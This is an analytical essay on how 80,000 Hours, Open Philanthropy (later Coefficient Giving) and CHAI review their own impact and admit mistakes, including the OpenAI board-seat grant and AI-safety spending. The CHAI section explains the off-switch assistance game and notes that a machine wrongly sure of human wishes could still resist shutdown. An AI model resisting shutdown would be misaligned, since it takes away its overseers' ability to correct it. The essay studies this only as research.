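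On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found out about in 2019. It thought the main problem was that it had been too quick to believe it had changed the long-term direction of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism, where other people and groups also help members change careers. The 2017 review had contained a clue, which was that people who changed their plans had most often first heard of 80,000 Hours through the movement.

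Several other errors had made the results look better than they were. When 80,000 Hours had only sped up a change, it had not properly counted the skills and credentials the person would have gained by waiting. Its confused estimates of opportunity costs had probably made its work look more cost-effective, and its case studies often sounded more optimistic than it intended. It also admitted that many donors had not found the score useful. Five changes it had once rated 100 or higher failed its new standard. The 2018 review had counted 21 changes at that level.

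Cotra's finding weakens an argument 80,000 Hours made in both 2016 and 2018, that its examples were uncertain individually but convincing as a group. Adding more cases helps if some estimates are too high and others too low, but not if staff overestimate their influence for the same reason in most of them. The finding does not undermine the claim that a few real successes would be enough to cover the costs.

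The importance of the correction depends on how much a career change is worth. By the donors' valuations, 80,000 Hours would still have produced more than ten times what it spent. By its own lower estimate, halving the value would leave it only slightly above its costs, or possibly below them once the money was included.

80,000 Hours spent about one person's working year in 2019 on two replacements for the score. One, which was unfinished at the end of the year, applied set criteria to a wide range of changes so that different staff members would reach the same rating more often. The other examined the most valuable changes in depth to assess what else had influenced the person and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours wrote that it was now "very unlikely" to take someone's claim that it had redirected their career "at face value".

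This was a serious public admission, though 80,000 Hours was not the first to find the problem, and its largest funder already knew. It was smaller donors and job candidates who learned something from the mistakes page. 80,000 Hours was also frank in its next review, reporting that it had probably produced fewer plan changes in each of 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, which it called disappointing given its higher budget. It shared a private version with a couple of its biggest donors in November 2020 and published an edited one in May 2021. 80,000 Hours expected to reach its target of $1.73 million without asking the public for money.

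### The mistakes page

The mistakes page has entries going back to 2012, grouped by review. Many are small, such as the 200 hours Todd spent finding and setting up an office. In one grave case, before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research, and the person on the call published work to advance their career. That person later regretted publishing it because they thought it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies.

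The entry on AI has gone out of date. In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours regretted giving the impression, from about 2017 to 2019, that AI was the only threat to the long-term future it cared about. Brenton Mayer, a staff member, had informally polled several people highly involved in effective altruism and compared their answers with the staff's views. Those people thought that 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as highly as it really did. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the movement working on AI as it really did.

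80,000 Hours responded by publishing broader lists of problems and careers, and a podcast episode that aired doubts about the focus on AI. It decided against publishing a post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because a similar post about earning to give had once affected readers more than 80,000 Hours intended, and because AI was still its top priority.

Readers exaggerated the organization's opinions, but they were right about where much of its effort was going. In the 2017 review it had called AI technical safety its largest focus area of the year, and over 15 people were in graduate school aiming to do such research because of its advice.

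In July 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to the entry. It wrote that its recent content had probably understated how much priority it gave to AI, which it now thought was probably the most pressing problem of our time. In early 2025 it made helping people work on artificial general intelligence its main focus and began spending somewhat less time on job listings in global health, climate change and animal welfare. The regret it expressed in 2020 could still have been sincere, because an organization can correct a false impression and later change its mind. The entry still ends in 2022, so a reader who relies on it will get an outdated idea of what 80,000 Hours does.

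The entry on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, dates from the review of 2021 and 2022. 80,000 Hours had presented him on its website as a good example of earning to give and had interviewed him on its podcast. It wrote that it deeply regretted the mistake of featuring him so prominently and had changed how it vets such stories. It removed most references to him but kept his profile and the podcast page, with notes about FTX's collapse. In 2023 it used him as a cautionary tale in a new edition of its career guide.

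An older entry describes another vetting failure, in which 80,000 Hours published a favorable interview about multi-level marketing that a reader had submitted, then took it down within an hour. The entry on Bankman-Fried covers only what 80,000 Hours published about him and omits whether he or FTX had given the organization money, which donors would want to know.

The page has gained no entries since early 2023, though someone updated the name of Cotra's employer to Coefficient Giving after that year. In an older introduction, 80,000 Hours said that it might make further updates as it learned more. In a later notice, it said that it no longer actively maintains the page, continues to learn from its mistakes internally, and considers its organizational reviews the best public source. But the latest review has no section on mistakes.

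### A review written without an appeal

80,000 Hours said at the start of its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that it had considered publishing nothing, because it was not raising money. It instead published a short version without "opinionated reflections or future plans". It warned that brevity made the review more positive than it would otherwise have been, because challenges are harder to write about clearly. The updates also focused on 2025, which had gone relatively well so far.

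80,000 Hours was more candid in its 2018 review, when it was asking for money, than in its 2025 review, when it did not need donors. In 2018, it discussed eight weaknesses and risks at length, including the possibility that its plan changes were worth much less than it thought. The 2025 review contains no comparable discussion and no total for plan changes. Needing donors apparently gave 80,000 Hours a reason to examine itself in public.

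After 80,000 Hours announced that it would leave its parent organization and asked for donations, a staff member answered a question on the EA Forum about cost-effectiveness. The staff member said that 80,000 Hours could not share much of its impact data because it included personal details or other people's analyses, but that it would work on the annual review in spring 2024 and might have more to share then. The next public review came out in 2025.

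80,000 Hours described its growth from 2022 to 2024 as "moderate", citing a 53 percent rise in headcount and a 30 percent rise in the hours people spent with its content. It listed its costs in a table further down but did not calculate how much they had grown. The figures below include that calculation.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | $6.66 million | $10.38 million | +56% |
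| Engagement hours | 445,955 | 578,733 | +30% |
| Cost per engagement hour | $14.93 | $17.94 | +20% |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,317 | -7% |
| Clicks on job listings | 431,602 | 961,519 | +123% |

Costs grew almost twice as fast as engagement. The cost per hour is only a rough guide, because it divides all costs by hours that exclude advising, the job board and most of the time from paid marketing. The job board did much better than the average, and in 2025 a new video program had already helped raise engagement to more than double the 2024 total. But a donor who read only the summary would not have learned that the cost per hour had risen.

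The review also does not compare the year with earlier plans. In its appeal for 2023 and 2024, 80,000 Hours gave a baseline budget of $13.7 million for 2024, excluding marketing. It spent $10.38 million that year, including about $3 million on marketing. It had warned that the amount it could raise would depend heavily on the funding available after FTX collapsed.

The largest setback in the review concerns advertising. In two and a half years 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media ads and payments to YouTube creators. It wrote that the results had generally been strong and had met or exceeded its expectations on average. An internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 then suggested that the ads were not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted, and it decided to cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million. The campaign had reached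 people, as the newsletter's subscribers had doubled to more than 560,000 by the end of 2024. 80,000 Hours disclosed the problem but did not call the spending a mistake, and it did not publish the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how far the results fell short.

### Benjamin Todd's oral history

In June 2022, the month after he stepped down, Todd recorded a history of the organization with Rob Wiblin, a colleague who had been there for most of it. 80,000 Hours released the recording in late 2023, with an advertisement for a new chief executive. They recall salaries of about £15,000 and an office behind a real-estate agency, where an early donor first reacted by asking "is this legal?"

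In a 2015 entry on its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours regretted becoming too closely associated with earning to give, which Wiblin called "our original sin". The entry partly blamed the press for loving the idea. Todd was franker, recalling that the organization had sought this coverage. It had a poster of a doctor and a banker with the question of who did more good, and it pitched MacAskill's argument for bankers as a news story. MacAskill appeared on one of Britain's biggest radio programs, and the team stayed up all night to build a website in time.

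Todd also said that one reason for starting 80,000 Hours was to have an organization that could feature existential risk prominently. This may well be right, since he remembered a colleague who was keen on the subject in 2012, but someone who heard of 80,000 Hours through the bankers story would not have guessed it.

Todd's main lesson is that 80,000 Hours should have been more focused, because it had too many programs. By his account, about five people worked mostly on the website from 2015 to 2017, and annual visits rose from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. The organization then brought back individual advising and started a podcast, a headhunting service and a job board, and traffic stopped growing until 2020. Todd still thinks the podcast was clearly worthwhile.

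80,000 Hours presented the same events differently at the time. In its review of 2018, it reported that traffic was constant and immediately added that people were spending 60 percent more time with its content each month. It said headhunting was probably at least as effective as advising, but admitted it had only preliminary data. Todd now says 80,000 Hours had no strong reason to think headhunting was twice as good as advising, and should have expanded advising first. His later judgment fits the results better, since 80,000 Hours paused headhunting in January 2021, partly because early data suggested it was less cost-effective than advising. It restarted the service in 2023.

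Todd's explanation, which credits focus, works less well for career changes. He calls 2017 an outstanding year for them, but the new programs also began that year. People took about two years on average between joining the newsletter and making a change rated 10, so the website work of 2015 may deserve some of the credit. But at the time, 80,000 Hours credited the advising it had resumed in February. In 2020 it offered a third explanation, that its rapid growth had brought in a new audience and a one-off burst of easy successes. The evidence does not show which explanation is right, though the one about focus is the easiest to turn into advice for other founders.

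Todd imagined that 80,000 Hours might one day hold 3,000 or even 5,000 advising calls a year. It held fewer calls in 2024 than in 2022, and had raised its bar for accepting applicants.

Both men talked openly about mistakes that wasted their time and made them less happy, including a move to California that 80,000 Hours reversed within about two years. They said much less about whether the organization had exaggerated its results. Todd recalled that the counterfactuals in the first few years were "super messy" and that people could have debated every case, although 80,000 Hours was then announcing how many changes it had "caused". He did not mention that Cotra had later checked the top cases and found the impact overstated. The recording predates the collapse of FTX, and Wiblin said only that "a fair bit has happened since then" in the introduction he added in late 2023.

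## Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving: a funder reviews itself

Open Philanthropy did not need the public's money in its first decade because Good Ventures paid for most of its grants. In the earliest days, staff got a grant approved by emailing Tuna. She and Moskovitz did not have to wait for an annual review to learn what their money was achieving. The posts that Coefficient Giving lists as its annual reviews came out between March and May, well after charities compete for American donors in December.

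A charity that depends on appeals has to persuade strangers before its reserves run out, whereas Open Philanthropy had to keep the confidence of two people who could see its work from the inside. It therefore had little reason to exaggerate in public, but also less reason to explain itself. It could send Cotra to check 80,000 Hours' impact claims, but no outsider had that kind of power over Open Philanthropy, and groups that hoped for its grants had a motive to keep their criticism mild.

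Open Philanthropy wanted job applications from its readers. In each of the four reviews it published from 2022 to 2025, it offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a person it hired.

### Goals beside results

In 2012 Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute's goals were too basic or too vague to judge it by. His own reviews at Open Philanthropy were easy to check because, from the 2016 review onward, he copied out the previous year's goals and wrote the results underneath.

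Karnofsky set out the 2016 goals below in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* and reported most of the results a year later in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*.

| Goal for 2016 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lay the groundwork for more grants on AI risk, with no set amount | About $11 million in grants |
| At least $10 million for biosecurity | A bit over $21 million |
| At least $10 million for criminal justice reform | About $20 million |
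| At least $10 million for farm animal welfare | About $15 million |
| About $10 million for other US policy work (a guess) | $3 million to $4 million, plus a renewal of unstated size |
| Separate from GiveWell by the end of the year | Missed; completed in 2017 |
| Publish a summary of lessons from the history of philanthropy | Missed |

Open Philanthropy met its targets for the major causes but missed those that depended most on staff time. Karnofsky attributed the misses to problems inside the organization. Separating from GiveWell had been more complicated than he expected, and Alexander Berger, who handled US policy, had spent much of his time on the separation and on helping colleagues.

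The targets Open Philanthropy met were also the easier ones. A funder backed by a willing billionaire can reach a spending goal by approving more grants, and Karnofsky wrote that it could "fairly easily" give away more if it tried. It is harder to find out whether the grants did any good. He could not yet point to any tangible effect of the AI grants, which is unsurprising because most of Open Philanthropy's grants were less than a year old.

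Open Philanthropy meant to answer that question but kept putting it off. In 2017 it finished an internal review of its AI grants, and Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it might publish a summary. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he made evaluating impact a major priority and hoped to understand the impact of one or two groups of grants much better by 2020. By the time of *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, his staff had finished one major case study. He kept the evaluations private, explaining that many drew on frank conversations with grantees. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, he reported that Open Philanthropy had "temporarily deprioritized" the work because of staff changes and a decision to look for new causes.

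Karnofsky quoted his old goals, so readers could see this goal slip. In the 2017, 2018 and 2019 reviews, he saw "hints of impact" from the grants for criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but he did not say the same of the AI grants.

The last goals reviewed this way were about growth. Open Philanthropy recommended roughly $400 million in grants in 2021, and Karnofsky and Berger, in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, aimed to double that in 2022 and triple it by 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended a little over $650 million in 2022. Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, attributed the change of plan to a fall in the stock market and dropped the 2025 goal. Open Philanthropy still came close to that goal, directing over $1 billion in 2025, though more than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

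### The review of 2023

Berger became sole chief executive in 2023, when Karnofsky decided to work on AI risk full-time. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) stopped quoting the previous year's goals and instead wrote a section on lessons learned. The change made promises harder for readers to check but gave them a franker account of what had gone wrong.

Berger's main regret was about staffing. Open Philanthropy's grants for global catastrophic risks, such as AI and pandemics, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff only doubled, so each person was handling over three times as much money. When ChatGPT drew politicians' and the public's attention to AI, Open Philanthropy had too few people to act on all the opportunities. Berger also admitted that he nearly missed the chance to hire Howie Lempel, who went on to manage all of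 its work on these risks, because he didn't know Lempel was available until a colleague told him.

Karnofsky had led the work on catastrophic risks during those years, and an organization can more easily admit errors made under a former leader. But Berger wrote that "we" had hired too slowly, and he blamed his own neglect for the near miss with Lempel.

The other admission that concerned catastrophic risks was about Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for it with a grant to Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. A permanent venue for workshops and conferences was meant to save the cost and trouble of renting private ones. FTX was then promising huge sums for the same causes, and because money seemed abundant, Open Philanthropy had lowered its standard for such grants. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised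 the standard again, decided that the abbey no longer met it, and asked Effective Ventures to sell.

Berger did not think this alone was a big problem. If a funder lost half the money it expected to have and would still make every one of its past grants, he thought, it had been too cautious. But he admitted that, as co-chief executive, he was wrong not to object. He had considered only the risk to Open Philanthropy, and had not foreseen that critics would treat an "effective altruist castle" as a symbol of hypocrisy, harming the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it.

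This admission is narrower than it first appears. Berger regretted the damage to other people's reputations more than the decision to spend charitable money on a large building, and his account omits the price. Critics were already mocking the purchase, so he was not revealing anything new. The staffing figures are better evidence of candor, because few outsiders would have worked them out.

### "Too slow" on AI safety

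A year later, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) made the more serious admission that Open Philanthropy's rate of spending on technical AI safety research had been "too slow". It had committed roughly $50 million in 2024, and about half of that seems to have gone to tests of what AI agents can do, which help people notice dangerous abilities but do not make the agents safer.

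One of his reasons was a shortage of qualified senior staff. Cotra had been managing these grants, but in 2024 she decided to focus on tracking AI progress and planning for the possibility that AI would transform the world within a few years. Open Philanthropy tried to hire an outside expert to replace her but failed. Peter Favaloro, who was already on the staff, took over late in the year.

The other reason was disappointment with the results of its earlier technical grants. Berger thought this disappointment had made Open Philanthropy slow to notice that the research was becoming more useful. Until recently, researchers had to reason about dangerous systems that did not exist yet. As AI models became more capable, they could start testing whether the predicted dangers appeared in real models, and then try remedies.

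Berger did not say which grants had disappointed him. Open Philanthropy had supported technical research at groups including MIRI, CHAI, Redwood Research and several universities. Naming the weak grants would have embarrassed their recipients and perhaps driven away other donors. But small donors often treat a large funder's grant as a sign of quality, and they could not tell whether he had changed his mind about a group they supported.

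Open Philanthropy's admission that it had spent too little also suited its plans. In the same review, Berger wrote that a central question was whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risk. His regrets about hiring and spending were arguments for a larger organization. The disappointment with past grants is a more credible admission because it did not support growth. It raised the possibility that more money would buy more research of the same kind.

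Berger was prouder of the early decision to enter the field. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, and Berger called that forecast and the spending that followed "very prescient". Such a cautious forecast would have been hard to prove wrong, but Karnofsky deserves credit for spending money on it when few philanthropists did. Berger's two judgments are compatible, because a funder can recruit good people into a field and still pay for a lot of research that leads nowhere.

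### Other donors and a new name

In its plans for 2018, 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy called outreach to other donors a relatively low priority. In November 2019 it announced its first close partnership on long-term risks, with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who started with about $5 million a year. It began looking for donors in earnest in 2024. By then Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending that would let Tuna and Moskovitz give away their fortune within their lifetimes, so further growth would have to come partly from other donors.

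Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 percent of the money in 2024. On 18 November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name and said it was increasing its efforts to help more funders. According to its press release, the existing programs would become funds that several philanthropists could join. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. Good Ventures was therefore probably still paying for most of the AI work.

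Open Philanthropy added staff because raising money takes different skills from giving it away. It hired its first communications director in 2024. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), she recalled that one of her top priorities was to reexamine how the organization presented itself. The team that works with other donors grew from two people to ten in 2025.

The public record was becoming less complete at the same time. Open Philanthropy's long-standing grants database generally left out money from other donors, partly to avoid taking credit for their giving. In March 2025, Berger warned that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organization's work and that he might retire it.

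### From "too slow" to "slow start"

Berger wrote the next review, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), as a personal letter. He reported that funding for technical AI safety had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants. The increase came partly from his invitation a year earlier for researchers to apply for at least $40 million.

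He now described the earlier failing more mildly, writing that the technical safety team had risen to the urgency of the moment after "the slow start I discussed last year". He linked to the older review, where readers could still find the original admission. But the program was already in its ninth year during this "slow start", since Open Philanthropy had made grants for technical safety research in 2016.

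Berger's explanation also changed. In 2025 he wrote that Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice how AI progress was making safety research more useful. In 2026 he wrote that his team had noticed this in early 2025 and responded. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the second would think Open Philanthropy had acted as soon as the opportunity appeared. In 2026 he also left out the disappointment with earlier grants, saying only that the field no longer lacked useful approaches to research and now needed money and people.

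Berger also admitted in the letter that people who expected artificial general intelligence soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. For several years he had told himself that rapid progress might continue while "on some level expecting" that it would slow down. At first he had doubted that AI risk was as important, or as easy to do something about, as his colleagues thought. In a footnote he added that extrapolating from recent progress, as he was now doing, is also how financial bubbles form.

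This may partly explain the slow spending, though Berger did not make the connection. A chief executive who half expects AI progress to stall has less reason to hire quickly or to reconsider a disappointing line of grants. Berger has since asked Claire Zabel, a longtime grantmaker, to lead preparations in case such AI arrives soon.

He warned in the letter that giving for AI might not increase dramatically in 2026, because he would rather build organizations that could use more money later. Giving did increase, and later that year Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave figures for a broader category that includes security and training people for the field. The organization had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

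### Who started the field

Berger wrote in the letter that he had struggled for years to describe the organization's record crisply. He included a short list of its biggest successes, which his staff had compiled while preparing for the name change. According to the entry on AI, the organization "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", beginning in 2015, seven years before the launch of ChatGPT.

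Other entries claim credit more carefully. The housing entry describes Open Philanthropy as the earliest major funder of the movement to build more homes. In a footnote to the malaria vaccine entry, Berger wrote that a scientist now on his staff, who had co-invented the vaccine as a student, deserved much more credit than the later funding did. He had also been more modest about AI in earlier reviews. In the 2023 review, he wrote that without Open Philanthropy, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help, and politicians would have acted more slowly. In the 2024 review, he said that it had supported such work since 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested.

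The field already existed in 2015. The Singularity Institute, by then MIRI, had been raising money from the public for fourteen years, and its donors had included Thiel and Tallinn. GiveWell's early page on the cause, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, mentions several small institutes and a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. Open Philanthropy's first AI grant was a contribution of $1,186,000 to that institute's grant program (Open Philanthropy, 2017), less than an eighth of Musk's gift. When Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, it argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that its plans would not duplicate those of other funders.

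The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the institute's 2015 open letters with helping to make AI safety a much more mainstream research topic. It also counts more than 40 academic publications by researchers who received the institute's grants. Open Philanthropy helped pay for those grants, so both organizations can claim some of the same papers.

The best argument for Open Philanthropy's claim to have "jumpstarted" the field is the amount it spent. In 2016 it made roughly $11 million in AI grants, more than ten times what MIRI had spent in 2014. Half of the 2016 money went to start CHAI, and a later five-year grant launched a center at Georgetown University that studies technology and national security. The claim is fair if "jumpstarted" means giving a small, poor field its first big push, but not if it means starting the field, which was already about fifteen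 years old.

Berger's main example is MATS, which trains people for research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a side project for a summer program, and the first group had five fellows. Later groups have had about 100, and MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. That is an impressive result for a small grant, but it does not show how many of them would have entered the field anyway. MATS accepts 4 to 7 percent of its applicants, so it can choose people who are already committed and able. Berger disclosed in a footnote that his wife had joined the MATS staff in December.

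A list of successes is also a poor guide to the value of the whole portfolio. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, Tuna said that many of the organization's bets would not succeed, and that one historic success could justify all the others. That is a reasonable approach to philanthropy, but a funder with one great success and a hundred failures could publish much the same list as one whose grants nearly all worked.

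### The OpenAI grant

Berger cited ChatGPT to show how early Open Philanthropy had been, without mentioning that Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. The March 2017 grant was for $10 million a year over three years and accounted for about three quarters of what Open Philanthropy gave in 2017 to reduce AI risk.

OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership" more than on what OpenAI would do with the money. The funder expected Karnofsky to visit about once a week and to encourage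 research on alignment.

The page is unusually open about personal connections. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most important laboratories largely on the views of its technical advisers. It did not point out that the group whose advice favored OpenAI therefore included two OpenAI employees.

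Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally each year and more deeply at the end of the three years, to assess whether it had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk. Karnofsky mentioned the grant once in his review of 2017, in a breakdown of spending. AI risk, biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare had together received about $95 million, against a forecast of $70 million to $90 million. Without the OpenAI grant the total would have been about $65 million, though he had published the forecast in the same month as the grant and may already have included the grant in it. He did not mention the grant in his reviews of 2018, 2019 or 2020, the last of which came out after the three years had ended.

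Open Philanthropy had not promised to publish its conclusions, and it may have done the reviews privately. Karnofsky later discussed the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had been bad for the world.

Critics objected within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The annual reviews support this, since the grants of 2015 and 2016 came to about $12 million. He argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI. The case against the grant is stronger now than when he wrote. Open Philanthropy knew that OpenAI worked mostly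 on making AI more capable. It gave its endorsement in exchange for influence, and it has not publicly identified anything that OpenAI did differently as a result.

The case for the grant begins with Open Philanthropy's prediction, which came true, that if transformative AI arrived early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on safety. A funder that believed this had good reason to want a board seat while OpenAI was small enough to listen. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter recalled that OpenAI had offered the seat casually, as an invitation to join in, and had not been desperate for the money. If so, OpenAI would probably have grown without Open Philanthropy, and the grant did little to speed up AI.

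But that defense makes the price harder to justify. If OpenAI did not need the money, Open Philanthropy might have obtained the same seat for much less, and, as Hoffman suspected, its approval may have been worth more to OpenAI than its cash. The two sides mainly disagree about what Karnofsky accomplished on the board. The same commenter was unsure what Karnofsky could legally share and pointed out that a director's influence is hard to prove. Those are good reasons to keep board discussions private, but they would not have prevented Open Philanthropy from saying whether it carried out the review it planned for the end of the grant and whether it concluded that OpenAI was making the world safer.

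## CHAI: progress reports from a university center

CHAI, Russell's center at Berkeley, has needed to ask the public for money much less than MIRI or CFAR has. It announced its opening on 29 August in *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of its initial funding came from Open Philanthropy, which granted it $5,555,550 over five years.

Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would make AI safety an accepted part of AI research and draw more people into it. It knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks it cared about. Russell thought the center could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had roughly $2.1 million from other sources but already had plans for most of it. He had also applied to the US National Science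 Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. CHAI's progress reports do not give the outcome of that application.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 percent chance that, in two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of its own technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation. Outsiders cannot check this from the progress reports, which give no budget.

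In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, about twice as much per year as before. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, by June 2022 CHAI had received more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $120,000 from EA Funds. Open Philanthropy had given about 95 percent of that total. In their progress reports, Russell and his staff wrote only that CHAI was funded by gifts from organizations and individuals, or from "independent donors", and did not name Open Philanthropy.

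### What CHAI set out to do

The founding grant listed topics that CHAI "may focus on". One was how a machine could learn what people value from their behavior, including behavior described in text or shown in video. Others were how to define goals in terms of vague words such as "health", and how to allow for people being inconsistent or wanting different things. Conn (2016) wrote more simply in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that CHAI would train AI systems to understand what a human really wants. None of this was strictly a promise, because it came with no dates or target results.

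Russell's larger aim was to change how the field builds AI. In what he calls the standard model, designers give a machine a fixed goal and the machine pursues it. He illustrates the danger with social media, where programs told to maximize engagement have, in his view, pushed people toward extremes. In his new model, the machine's purpose is to help people get what they want, but it starts out unsure what that is and learns from what they do.

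CHAI's main mathematical version of this is the assistance game. A person and a machine both score points for how well things turn out for the person, but only the person knows the scoring rule. Suppose the machine estimates a 60 percent chance that its plan will gain 10 points and a 40 percent chance that it will lose 10. If it goes ahead, its expected score is 2 points. If it lets the person switch it off whenever the plan is bad, its expected score is 6, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone that it would not have if it were certain the plan was good.

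### The report of 2020

*CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), which Russell wrote with his staff, covered CHAI's first four years in 38 pages. It described fourteen outputs, including Russell's book *Human Compatible* and a new edition of the AI textbook he co-wrote, which almost 1,500 universities used. It also listed the governments he had advised, the newspapers that had reviewed his book and the conferences where he had spoken.

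CHAI profiled four former students and gave their citation counts. The first, Dorsa Sadigh, was an assistant professor at Stanford with 62 publications and 1,201 citations. By CHAI's count, 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016 were on topics directly related to its goals. But she might well have done much of this work without CHAI. She came from another Berkeley professor's laboratory, through a collaboration with Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's faculty, and finished her doctorate in 2017, about a year after CHAI opened. CHAI wrote only that the students had received "significant training" from it or its professors, and did not try to estimate its counterfactual impact on their careers, as 80,000 Hours had done for the people it advised.

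CHAI asked people at its 2020 workshop about its influence, and a little over half reported making significant changes to their work because of the event. Cotra's interviews about 80,000 Hours are a reason to be careful with such answers.

In the report, Russell and his staff were fairly frank about the research itself. They wrote that the off-switch result was only a partial solution, because a machine that wrongly believed it already knew what people wanted could still resist being shut down. They said they were "in only the first phase" of making the new model practical, and they did not expect the field to abandon the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it. Their three pages of plans include a long list of unanswered questions. They were admitting that the work was unfinished, which is easier than admitting that some of it had failed. None of the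 three progress reports describes a project that CHAI had tried and given up.

CHAI may have written the report with its funders in mind. The founding grant had less than a year to run, and the report cites Tallinn for the number of people who had watched a film by Russell about autonomous weapons. That December, CHAI (2020) announced a gift of $799,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money. Open Philanthropy renewed its grant a month later.

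The next report, *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), was much less careful and reused the 2020 overview almost word for word. In April 2022, when CHAI was in its sixth year, the report again introduced an account of the center's "first four years". It gave the same number of affiliated faculty, 18, although it later announced eight new ones. It referred readers to a "Future Plans" section that was no longer there. It also repeated that the work was in only its first phase, so a reader could not tell whether the work had advanced since 2020.

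The new material was mostly numbers. In 18 months, CHAI's researchers had published 54 papers, six students had finished doctorates, and Russell had given 29 invited talks, including the BBC's Reith Lectures.

### 2020 and 2023 compared

The last of the three, *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023* (Russell, 2023), covers a year in which ChatGPT made AI risk front-page news and a topic in parliaments.

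| | 2020 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Four years | One year |
| Research | 14 outputs explained, with a full list of papers | 32 papers by student researchers, listed with little explanation |
| Students | Four profiles | Four new doctorates, with employers |
| Workshop | 150 people; over half said they changed their work | Over 200 people; "enthusiastic" feedback |
| Talks and media | Hundreds of talks since 2016 | Hundreds of talks and media appearances in a year |
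| Policy | List of bodies advised | Meetings, mostly with dates |
| Assistance games | The center of the research | One of five topics |
| Progress of the new model | "Only the first phase" | No assessment |
| Research plans | Three pages | None |
| Abandoned projects | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The 2023 report covers policy better, since dated meetings are easier to check than a list of institutions, but it is weaker on almost everything a donor would need to judge the research. Even the paper counts do not show whether output rose or fell, because CHAI counted papers by all its researchers in 2022 but only those by student researchers in 2023.

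Some of the 2020 plans had worked out. A CHAI student started a podcast within three months, the workshop grew, and CHAI hired a scientist to work on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. Neither later report mentions the global seminar series CHAI had planned. Unlike Karnofsky, who went back over his goals at Open Philanthropy, Russell did not return to the list of open questions and mark which ones his group had answered.

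The only failures CHAI discussed at length in 2023 were in other people's systems. Its researchers had found a way to use a strategy that Russell and his staff called silly to beat Go programs that normally defeat the best human players. The result was impressive and supported their argument that nobody should trust a system merely because it seems to work.

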